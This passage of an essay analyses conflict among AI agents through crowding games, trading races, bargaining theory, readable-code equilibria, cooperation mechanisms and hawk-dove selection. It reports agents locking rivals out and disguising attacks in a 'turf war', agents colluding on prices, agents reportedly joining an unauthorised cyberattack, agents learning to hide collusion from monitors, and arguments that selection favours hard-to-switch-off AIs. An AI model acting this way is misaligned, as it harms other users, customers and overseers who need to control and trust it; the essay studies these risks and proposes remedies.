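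Paliskara and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and the problems varied considerably by model and setting. Trouble between agents with different users is therefore not unique to Claude. However, the study did not repeat the turf-war experiment, so it can't show whether other developers' models would lock each other out.

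Finally, the agents in Anthropic's experiment competed over only one thing, which program would be in service. They had their own machines and did not need to take computing power or money from each other to keep working. Only one program could be in service at a time, so they could not split the difference. Agents that are short of memory or processing time can share it, so they might settle sooner. But they also have a reason to fight that lasts beyond one task, because there will be another job to run afterwards.

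## Can agents ruin a shared resource without attacking anyone?

Agents can make a shared resource nearly useless just by asking for it at the same time. This crowding takes only ordinary requests, whereas the three agents in Anthropic's turf war had to find and stop each other's programs. An agent can contribute to crowding without knowing that it has rivals. The damage depends on how scarce the resource is, how often the agents ask and how alike they are. Crowding can also turn into a race if the fastest agents get served first.

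### The crowding game

The economist Brian Arthur introduced the standard model of crowding, the El Farol Bar problem, in 1994. It is named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that is fun unless too many people go. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) points out how much the model simplifies by assuming that everyone always wants to go and that they all decide independently and at the same moment.

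The same model fits N agents that share a resource with capacity C. If C or fewer ask for a unit in a round, each gets one. If more than C ask, the resource is overloaded, and in the simplest version nobody gets anything.

Forecasting doesn't solve the problem, because when all the agents share a forecast, acting on it makes it wrong. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) notes that agents with identical prediction rules would either fall into regular cycles or use the capacity inefficiently.

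Agents can do better by choosing at random. If each requests a unit with probability C/N, average demand equals capacity. With seven agents and two units, the chance of exactly *a* requests is:

(number of ways to pick *a* agents out of 7) × (2/7)ᵃ × (5/7)⁷⁻ᵃ

This gives a 9.5% chance of no requests in a round, 26.6% of one and 31.9% of two. The other 32% of rounds end in overload. Random choice is still wasteful, since the agents use an average of only 0.9 of the two units per round. If they took turns in pairs, they would use both units every round.

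### When agents move together

Correlation measures how closely two agents' choices match, from 0 for independent choices to 1 for identical ones. Dhwanil Mori and Neil Johnson, in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, show how it affects demand. If each agent makes a request with probability *p* and every pair has correlation ρ, then:

Variance of demand = N × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

With seven agents, a correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the variance, and perfect correlation multiplies it by seven. Mori and Johnson conclude that correlation makes overload more likely, which is often true, but the seven-agent case shows an exception. In the table, each agent still makes a request with probability 2/7, and agents in the same group always make the same choice.

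| How the agents decide | Rounds with overload | Average requests in an overloaded round | Units used per round, out of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 32% | 3.4 | 0.90 |
| Two groups of three, and one agent alone | 49% | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| All seven together | 29% | 7 | 0 |

Groups of three cause more overloads because a single group is too big for the two units. A herd of seven causes slightly fewer overloads than independent agents do, but nobody gets a unit, since either all seven ask or none do. The share of rounds with overload can therefore be a poor measure of how badly agents coordinate.

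### Does more intelligence make crowding worse?

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) compared five kinds of population, mostly with seven agents and one to six units. An agent's language model read the request counts from recent rounds and predicted the next one. Code outside the model converted that prediction into a probability that there would be room. Each agent also had a disposition between 0 and 1. Agents at 1, called followers, acted on their model's prediction, and agents at 0, called anti-followers, did the opposite.

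| Level | Language models | Do agents adapt? | Do they form groups? | Overload when the resource is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No | Lowest |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No | Highest |
| 3 | Different | No | No | Between levels 1 and 5 |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No | Between levels 5 and 2 |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes | Between levels 3 and 4 |

The ranking changed when capacity reached about half the number of agents, or C/N = 0.5. Above that point, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overload fell almost to zero once C/N passed 0.6. Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents. The paper's advice to a city with seven electric cars is to run identical cheap software in the cars if it has two chargers, and to invest in varied models that learn if it has five.

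At level 5, the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither. This limited how many could move together, which helped when the resource was scarce but hurt when it was plentiful. With 15 agents, forming groups cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for six, but raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for ten.

In the scarcest case, with one unit for seven agents, Level 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, while its followers won 84.2% of the time. If each agent had asked for the unit with probability 1/7, they would have overloaded the resource in only 26% of rounds.

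Johnson's scoring also counts holding back during an overload as a win, so a high win rate doesn't show that a favoured few profited from the breakdown. Only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so at most 8.5 points of the followers' 84.2% can have come from using the resource. They won mainly by holding back while others overloaded it. For example, if the models predict a 10% chance of room, a full follower requests the resource 10% of the time and a full anti-follower 90%. Three such anti-followers alone would overload the single unit in 97% of rounds.

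The models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they included GPT-2 from 2019. Johnson argues that small devices without a reliable connection would run models of this size. But the models only predicted the next number in a list, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that can reason about each other. Johnson also built in part of the grouping by spreading the starting dispositions evenly from follower to anti-follower and using code outside the models to group agents with similar dispositions.

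Level 1 is an odd standard for low intelligence, because its agents did not use a language model to decide. Johnson calculated their results by assuming that each asks with probability C/N, which depends on the capacity, but agents at the higher levels never learned the capacity. Level 1's success under scarcity may therefore support giving agents the right odds more than it supports keeping them simple.

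Mori and Johnson tested much larger models and told them both the capacity and the number of agents. With four agents and two units of capacity, a group of models that included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies overloaded it in 53.8%. Choosing at random would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

Correlation alone can't explain the larger models' result. An overload takes at least three requests here, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that the agents made at least 2.2 requests per round on average. That average is above the capacity, whether or not the agents' requests were correlated.

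Instructions mattered even more than model size. In runs with three agents and one unit, models told to be cautious overloaded it 25% of the time, and models told to be optimistic did so 89% of the time. The large and small models may also have had different instructions of this kind, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that greater ability caused the overloads. Caution also had a drawback, because the longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds among the agents that rarely asked.

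### Agents built on one model choose alike

People facing the same choice usually vary more than copies of one model do. In an experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their line of work the name "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other.

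*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in 16 models and 301 people. It gave them open-ended tasks, such as naming any city in the world, and counted how often two people, or two copies of one model, gave the same answer.

| What the instructions rewarded | Two people agreed | Two copies of one model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
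| The same answer as the other | 31% | 72% |
| A different answer from the other | 4% | 27% |

The crowding game resembles the last row, where agents do well by avoiding each other. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but picked the same obscure thing. They did better when the researchers had them list many answers and choose one at random. Their similarity hurt them here, but it probably made truces easier in Anthropic's turf war.

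A better model may therefore lose its advantage as more rivals adopt it. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose one of two sides. Each agent on the less popular side gained a point, and the rest lost one. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points more per round than the Flash-Lite agents. With two or three Pro agents the advantage disappeared, and with six the Pro agents scored 0.33 points less.

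The correlation between Pro agents was about 0.24 in the smaller groups, so two of them chose the same side roughly 62% of the time. That is enough to hurt a group of six, because the group forms the majority whenever its members agree. Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number to help vary its choices, but few choices followed the number and the advantage didn't return. The results come from one to three runs per setting, and the single agent's lead was smaller than its standard error.

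Using models from different companies helps, but perhaps not enough. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and compared the parts of their responses that the gap between a share's price and its true value didn't explain. These parts were more alike between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such traders would still leave about half of one trader's unexplained variation.

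Acting alike isn't always harmful, though. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to true value as language models replaced traders that bought and sold at random. But when every model received the same false commentary, prices strayed five to seven times as far from true value as in a market with only random traders. In the crowding game, even accurate information doesn't remove the problem, because agents that all learn of a free unit may all ask for it.

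### How crowding becomes a race in speed

An agent in the bar model can ask only once per round. Many real systems accept the first request that arrives after a place opens, so asking more often helps, and this can start a contest like the one with guard scripts. Suppose ten agents each poll a queue once a second. If one switches to thirty times a second, it sends 77% of the requests and gets about that share of the places. Once the others do the same, each agent's share returns to 10%, and the system has to handle thirty times as much traffic as it did at the start.

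Something similar may have happened in the run of Anthropic's job-queue test in which agents sent 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 per job. This was a race only if the agents sped up in response to each other, and Anthropic does not say whether they did or all chose a high rate from the start. It also does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had sent fewer requests. Still, a user who looked only at whether jobs got through would have a reason to choose the agent that polled fastest.

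Financial firms have run a race of this kind for years. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced it to stock exchanges processing each order the moment it arrives. Suppose a firm has offered to sell a share for $10.00 when news raises its value to $10.02. The firm tries to withdraw its offer while nine equally fast rivals try to buy at the old price. Only one of the ten messages can arrive first, so the firm has a 10% chance of withdrawing the offer in time.

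A faster connection would protect the firm, but it would also help the firm trade on its rivals' outdated offers. Even a firm that only wants to avoid losses therefore pressures the others to speed up, as in the security dilemma. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm pays for speed. Investors cover the firms' losses through a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

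The sums are large. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, describes a privately built cable from 2010 that cost $300 million and shortened the round trip for data between New York and Chicago by about three thousandths of a second. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimated that firms compete for about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, though they may spend less than that on speed. The races add about 0.005% to the cost of trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, which few investors would notice.

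More competition doesn't end the race. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) explains that new rivals only raised the speed a firm needed to win. Budish and colleagues proposed changing the rule instead. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then process them together at a single price. A lead of three thousandths of a second would then matter only if news arrived in the last 3% of that interval. Otherwise, all firms could respond in time, and those that wanted the share would have to outbid each other. As of 2024, major exchanges had not adopted the idea, though some markets had tested related ones.

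A job queue could work similarly. It could collect requests for a minute, count each agent once and then draw lots, which would remove any reason to poll thirty times a second. It would need a reliable way to tell agents apart, because an agent posing as ten would get ten chances.

### Is crowding as wasteful as open attack?

Crowding can waste as much of a resource as fighting does. In the simplest contest, seven agents would use up 86% of a night of server time by fighting over it. In the crowding game, no agent devotes anything to weapons, yet seven independent agents leave 55% of the capacity unused, and groups of three leave 93% unused.

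These losses depend heavily on what the system does when too many agents request capacity. If it served two of them and turned the rest away, the seven independent agents would use 77% of the capacity instead of 45%. No such rule can repair some of the damage an attack can do. An agent can resubmit a rejected job, but it may be unable to recover files that a rival has deleted.

In other ways, crowding is harder to stop. Removing administrator rights would have prevented the lockouts in Anthropic's turf war, but it wouldn't stop a flood of requests that each agent has permission to send. Agents may also find it harder to reach an agreement. The agents in the turf war could agree on a truce once they noticed each other, but an agent in a crowded queue may see only that the system keeps rejecting its requests.

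## What could keep competing agents from escalating?

Competing agents could avoid escalation by agreeing how to divide the resource, if each can rely on the other to keep to the agreement. Fighting wastes part of what they compete for, so both would usually prefer some division to a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fail to reach such deals. Leaders know before a war that it will kill people and use up money. If they could foresee where the border would end up, they could move it there without fighting and avoid those losses.

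Fearon concluded that a motive for fighting doesn't explain a war unless something also prevented a deal. The same applies to the security dilemma, in which one agent's guard script may seem threatening to another. That alone doesn't explain why the two can't negotiate.

### The deal that fighting would lead to

Suppose two agents can split a twelve-hour night on a server or fight for all of it. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and if they fight, each loses tokens and progress equivalent to two hours of work. A fight then gives each agent 0.5 × 12 − 2 = 4 hours on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than four hours.

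More generally, if Agent A wins with probability *p* and fighting costs each side *c* hours, both prefer a deal when A's share lies between:

12*p* − *c* and 12*p* + *c*

If A's chance of winning is 75%, this range runs from 7 to 11 hours. A would then rather fight than accept half the night, even though half sounds fair. The range is still four hours wide, equal to the total the two agents would lose by fighting.

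### Why agents might miss the deal

Agents can fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. If both believe they have a 75% chance of winning, each demands at least seven of the night's twelve hours, so no split satisfies both. The same happens whenever their estimates add up to more than 133%.

Competing agents could tell each other how strong they are, but each gets a bigger share if the other thinks it is strong, so each has a reason to bluff. Proving strength can also mean giving up an advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. Similarly, if an agent proves its strength by showing a rival the flaw it would exploit, the rival can fix the flaw.

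Copies of one model with the same access rights should face this obstacle less than people do, since each copy can judge the other's ability from its own. Agents from different developers probably face it about as much as people do, because software is easy to inspect but also easy to hide.

Even agents that agree about how strong each of them is may be unable to trust each other's promises. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe a promise of peace. The threat of later retaliation doesn't help, because the victim would be dead, and agents in a survival game are in the same position.

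Suppose that whichever agent on the server strikes first wins 90% of the time. Striking first is then worth 8.8 hours, and no split can give both agents that much. In this example, the agents can't sustain peace once the first striker's chance of winning exceeds two thirds. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first was often so large between states. He thought it more often made deals harder to reach by narrowing the range of splits both sides would accept. The advantage could be larger between AI agents, because one program can stop another within a second.

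A promise can also fail because one side is about to get stronger. Suppose two agents will share a server for ten nights, and whoever wins a fight keeps it for all the remaining nights. They are evenly matched tonight, but tomorrow A's owner will upgrade it, raising its chance of winning to 90%. An even split would give each agent 60 hours, while fighting tonight would give each an average of only 58. But after the upgrade, A could abandon the split and demand at least 95 of the remaining 108 hours. Even if A gave B the whole first night, B would end up with at most about 25 hours, so B does better by attacking now.

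This could happen often among agents, since owners can upgrade them quickly. Fearon notes that the rising side can sometimes prevent the attack by giving up some of its new strength. For example, Agent A could surrender its administrator rights before the upgrade.

Finally, the prize may be hard to divide. Fearon finds this the least convincing explanation for war, because states can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

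Computing time is much easier to divide than a throne, but the tasks that need it are often hard to divide. Suppose two agents are competing for twelve hours of computing time, and each has a job that needs ten. An even split is useless to both. If a fight uses up two hours, the winner can still finish, so at even odds both agents would rather fight than split the time. Fearon assumes that leaders don't prefer such gambles, which is reasonable for most governments but not for agents with all-or-nothing tasks. A coin toss would solve the problem, since it gives each agent the same chance as a fight without the losses.

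The agents may lack the authority to agree to that coin toss. An agent told only to finish by morning has no permission to accept a 50% chance of failure, or to pay a rival from its owner's account. Agents probably face this obstacle more than heads of state do, although their owners can remove it by adding a sentence to the instructions.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Software may help make promises believable. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) pointed out that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In the paper's example, two programmers each submit a program that decides whether to share disk space. Each programmer does best by using the other's space without sharing their own, so ordinary reasoning leads both to refuse to share.

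The same idea works for the original choice about arming, where two unarmed agents complete six hours of work each and two armed agents complete three. An agent that arms alone completes eight hours and leaves its rival with one. Suppose Agent A submits this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, hold off. Otherwise, arm.*

| Agent B's program | What A's program does | Hours B completes |
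|---|---|---|
| Identical to A's | Holds off | 6 |
| Always arms | Arms | 3 |
| Always holds off | Arms | 1 |

Agent B's best choice is to submit the same program. Any other program fails the comparison, so A arms and B completes at most three hours. A is in the same position, so neither gains by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The agents don't need to trust each other because each program checks the other before it acts.

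Tennenholtz also proved, much more generally, that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. On the server, that minimum is three hours. The agents could sustain a very uneven deal in which A arms on half the nights and B never does, giving A an average of 7 hours and B 3.5. It is also an equilibrium for both programs to always arm. Readable code can enforce a deal, but the agents still have to settle on one.

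### What could go wrong with readable code

The simplest program is brittle. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the two files differ and both agents arm, even though their programs would do the same thing. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a less brittle program, which cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what its opponent would do against it.

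The program simulates its opponent to predict its move. The opponent may simulate the program in turn, which could go on forever. The small probability prevents this. If it is 5%, each level of simulation has a 5% chance of stopping with "hold off", so two such programs need about twenty levels on average. That answer then passes back up the chain, and both programs hold off. A rival that always arms would average 3.25 hours against this program, still far less than the 6 it would get by cooperating.

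Oesterheld's program works regardless of how its rival's code is written, but it works less well in larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that programs of this type can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's result unless they share a source of random numbers.

Agents built on language models are harder to read than either program because most of their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret reliably. Comparing the files would show that two agents use the same model, but they could still act differently if they had different instructions or had seen different things. An agent could simulate its rival only if it had the rival's model, instructions and memory, which the rival's owner may want to keep private.

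A rival could also show one program and run another. Tennenholtz avoided this by having a shared computer run the programs the players submitted. Someone has to control that computer, so the agents still depend on a trusted outsider.

More practically, an agent could let a small, readable program make the key decision. The agents on the server could each give a twenty-line script their right to stop other programs, and agree on a trusted machine to run both scripts. Each agent would then need to understand only the other's script and the limits on what the other's model can do outside the script, not the model itself.

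### Can language models read a rival's intentions?

Agents could use language models to judge an opponent's program instead of relying on exact comparison. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using the models as "approximate interpreters" of the program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability by giving models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one.

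Mistakes at that rate need not destroy cooperation. If two agents would both hold off, but each misreads the other 12% of the time and arms, they would still complete about 5.6 hours each on average, compared with 3 if they always armed. However, the 239 programs came from a public library, and a rival that writes its code to mislead could cause many more mistakes.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on Kimi K2 write programs to play two games, with ten rounds of revision. Before each revision, an agent could read its opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive where it helped did not substantially outperform their opponents. But readable code didn't guarantee that cooperative agents won out when the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over. In the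 other game, where agents collected coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their own score displaced both the cooperative and the deceptive agents.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players submitted strategies in ordinary language instead of code. In each encounter, a language model read both players' strategies and applied one of them to decide whether that player would split a sum of money with the other or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 made these decisions for every pairing of nine strategies. The winning strategy shared only with strategies that would share with it, and scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping the money came last with 40.4. Two other models each made the same decision as Claude in at least 78 of the 81 cases.

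Some of the cooperative strategies still fought each other. One punished anyone who shared with exploiters, including players that always shared. Another punished anyone who took from players that always shared. The two therefore took from each other, although both were trying to discourage exploitation. Real agents with different ideas of fairness could clash in the same way.

Glass's game is also easier than real life because the model that applied the strategies carried out every promise in them, so no player could write "I share with those who share" and then take the money. The results suggest that conditional promises are worth making when something enforces them, but they don't show how to enforce such promises on a server.

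### Which outside arrangements help most?

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to support cooperation. They told six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to maximise their own points in four games where selfish play hurts everyone. In the table, 0% means all players act selfishly and 100% means they all cooperate fully.

| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the possible gain |
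|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation | Agents change partners and see records of past behaviour | 23% to 32% |
| Repetition | Agents keep the same partners and don't know when the game will end | 59% |
| Mediator | Agents can let a program with published rules choose for them | 70% |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

In theory, repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation. In practice, reputation worked least well, and a more detailed record made it work even less well. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted towards higher-scoring models, repetition, mediators and contracts each achieved about 99% or more of the gain from full cooperation. Selection can therefore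 favour peaceful agents if the rules reward peaceful behaviour.

The experiment's software enforced the contracts and carried out the mediator's decisions. In a real system, someone has to do this, and Reid and colleagues distinguish systems by who could do it. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may agree on shared rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The first remedies in the next table suit a single organisation best, while identity, reputation and liability matter more when agents have different owners.

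| Remedy | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduler or owner allocates the resource | The need to trust a rival's promise | Idle capacity, and an authority that no agent can override |
| Separate workspaces | The means to attack | Less shared work |
| Verified identity | Doubt about who did what | Some privacy, and a register to maintain |
| Reputation | The gain from breaking a promise once | Records, and a harder start for newcomers |
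| Liability | The owner's gain from an aggressive agent | Investigations after the damage |
| A rule to stop and ask a person | Conflicts that agents have no authority to settle | Delay, and someone to answer |

A scheduler removes most of the dilemma if the agents can't change its decisions. But it has to rank jobs by urgency, and every agent has a reason to call its own job urgent. The owner can limit this by giving each agent a fixed number of priority hours, so an agent who exaggerates tonight has fewer left for tomorrow. Drawing lots, as in a queue that handles a minute's requests together, avoids ranking jobs by urgency but may put a trivial one first.

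Agents with separate workspaces can't harm or help each other's work. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game from shared code. Agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, and their changes conflicted so often that few made it into the finished code. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

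Verified identity would expose an agent that disguises its attack as someone else's, as some did in the turf war. It can't show what an agent will do next, because the owner can change the agent's instructions without changing its name. Reputation also depends on identity. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". An agent with a bad record could return under a new name, so it would make more sense to attach the record to the owner.

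Liability changes how much an owner gains from arming its agent. In the original server example, arming adds two hours to an agent's own work and takes five from its rival's, whatever the rival does. If the owner had to compensate the rival's owner for those five hours, it would lose more than it gained by arming. This would still be true on average as long as investigators identified the culprit in more than 40% of cases. Liability works less well if the damage exceeds what the owner can pay or if nobody can trace the agent.

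A rule to stop and ask a person best fits conflicts like the one over programming languages, where no agent had the authority to choose. But an agent that stops while its rival carries on loses the server, so the rule needs a default that binds both sides, such as an even split or a freeze on changes until someone replies. Without one, a rival could even provoke a dispute to make the rule-abiding agent stop. Frequent questions would also tire the people who answer them, so owners should settle predictable conflicts in advance.

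For one company's server, I would expect a scheduler and restricted rights to do far more than teaching agents to negotiate.

### When peace becomes collusion

Agents can avoid conflict with each other in ways that harm other people, as the vending-machine cartels did. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents buy goods at the same wholesale price of 10 and resell them, and told each agent to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut each other until the price falls close to 10.

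When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Competing sellers would also end up with similar prices near 10, so matching prices alone don't prove collusion. The private messages are much clearer evidence of it.

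A cartel and a truce can hold for the same reason. Suppose four sellers, each with a cost of 10 per unit, charge 15 and split 100 sales a round evenly, for a profit of 125 each. One that charges 14.99 takes every sale and earns 499. If the others respond by cutting their prices to 10 for good, three more rounds of lost profit wipe out its gain. A truce over servers lasts when each agent expects to lose more from renewed fighting than it would gain from one surprise attack.

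Anderson reports that in 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently cooperated without authorisation in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some of the agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

Many of the remedies for conflict could also make collusion easier. Agents that can exchange messages can agree on prices, and reputation helps them punish a seller that undercuts the others. If agents can read each other's code or sign enforceable contracts, their cartel could be almost impossible to break. *CoopEval* counts only the players' gains in its scores, so a perfect score in a pricing game could mean that customers paid the most.

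Agreements between agents are therefore better judged by who they harm than by whether the agents cooperate. Two agents that take turns on a server harm nobody if both jobs finish on time, while a price cartel harms customers. Owners could let agents agree on how to share machines but not on what prices to charge, and could require them to record every agreement where the people it affects can read it.

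Such a rule wouldn't catch sellers that coordinate through public prices, and hiding the prices would make it harder for customers to compare them. Penalising suspicious messages may also fail. Anderson warns that if developers train agents against a monitor while collusion still earns a high reward, the agents may learn to hide the collusion. Anderson also recommends a monitor built on a different model, ideally from a different family. Investigators can also look at results. If every seller's cost is 10 and the price stays at 15, investigators have a reason to look more closely, even without a message agreeing to that price.

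## Where would a long arms race among agents end?

A long arms race among agents could settle into a balance, repeat in cycles, leave one agent or coalition in control, or ruin the system the agents share. The outcome depends largely on how much an agent loses when it is defeated and on who decides which agents stay in use. The outcome matters most where agents have many owners and nobody allocates the resource or enforces agreements, because a race can then run for many rounds.

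### How many fighters can a population support?

Animals of the same species often compete but seldom kill each other. In many snake species, for example, males wrestle without using their fangs. Biologists had usually explained this restraint as good for the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), Maynard Smith and Price argued that it also benefits the individual animal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) presents the simplest version of the idea, the hawk-dove game. Two individuals want a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent backs down. A dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks, and two doves share the resource. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of suffering an injury that costs C. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* works through a case where V is 2 and C is 10:

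| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **A hawk gets** | (V − C)/2 = −4 | V = 2 |
| **A dove gets** | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

If *h* is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk's average payoff is 2 − 6*h* and a dove's is 1 − *h*. The two are equal when *h* is 20%. Below that share hawks do better than doves and spread, and above it they do worse and decline, so the population settles at 20% hawks and 80% doves. More generally, the stable share of hawks is V/C when V is less than C.

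In this hawk-dove game, hawks never die out, but only 4% of encounters are between two hawks. The average payoff is 0.8 for hawks and doves alike, compared with 1 in a population of only doves. The game doesn't include improvements in weapons, so it can show how common fighting becomes but not how well armed the fighters are.

### What if losing costs less?

If an owner can restore a defeated agent from a copy, the agent loses only its work since the last save and the time it takes to restart. In the next table, the prize stays at 2 while the loss from defeat falls.

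| Cost of losing a fight | Stable share of hawks | Encounters that become fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

As defeat does less harm, hawks become more common, and they take over once the harm from losing is no greater than the value of the prize. The average payoff falls to zero at that point, then rises again as fights become almost harmless. Backups can therefore leave agents worse off before they leave them better off. Frequent saves made arming less attractive when two agents armed only out of fear, because the saves protected an unarmed victim, but here they also protect the attacker.

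Restoring a defeated agent doesn't remove its owner's costs. Suppose each defeat costs the owner 10 in repairs and missed deadlines, but owners keep whichever agents win the most prizes. That measure ignores the cost of defeat, so every agent becomes a hawk and the owners lose an average of 4 per encounter. If owners subtract their losses from the prizes before choosing which agents to keep, the stable share of hawks returns to 20%. If the losses fall on outsiders, owners have no such reason to limit the number of hawks.

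Maynard Smith and Price also simulated animals that could retreat, fight by safe conventional methods or fight dangerously. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury. Hawks, which always fought dangerously, averaged −19.5 points against each other. "Retaliators", which fought conventionally unless the opponent fought dangerously, averaged 29 against each other. In a population of retaliators, hawks averaged −18.1, and no other strategy did better than retaliating.

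Animals that never fought dangerously did as well among retaliators as the retaliators themselves, so they could become more common by chance. Once they made up more than about 7% of the population, testing opponents with an occasional dangerous move became advantageous. Agents could face the same problem, because a program that probes for undefended rivals gains more when more rivals are undefended.

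Two changes made hawks the best strategy. The first raised the chance of serious injury from a single dangerous move from 10% to 90%, which rewards striking first. Agents that can stop a rival with a single command resemble this case. The second made retreating unhurt as bad as being seriously injured, as it is for an animal that fights only once in its life. Agents in a survival game are in a similar position, because one that backs down may never get another chance.

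### Does competition select for selfish agents?

The hawk-dove game models how common each of two given types becomes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) considers which traits will spread as people copy, change and replace AI systems, and concludes that selfish ones will. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it.

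The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects many different agents because companies, armies and people will adapt them to different tasks. Traits persist because developers reuse designs and data from earlier systems. Some kinds of agent spread faster because people copy successful ones and abandon others.

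Hendrycks's next premise is that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. For example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has all the options of a law-abiding agent plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes do better. An agent that is hard to switch off also tends to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

The final premise is that competition will be strong enough to weaken safety measures. In that case, the most influential agents will be selfish even if some developers build unselfish ones. Hendrycks warns that continued arms races could produce "a world full of AIs locked in perpetual conflict".

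Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and meeting them doesn't show that selfishness will spread. Hendrycks's examples of things that meet them include musical genres and car designs. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich add domestic dogs. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and an aggressive dog often gets no chance to breed. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with a broad sense of natural selection, which includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses.

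Developers and users choose AI systems, so they could select for restraint. Boudry and Friederich don't assume they always will, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AI. But they point out that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines, for example, compete partly on safety because passengers care about it, and regulators set standards. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

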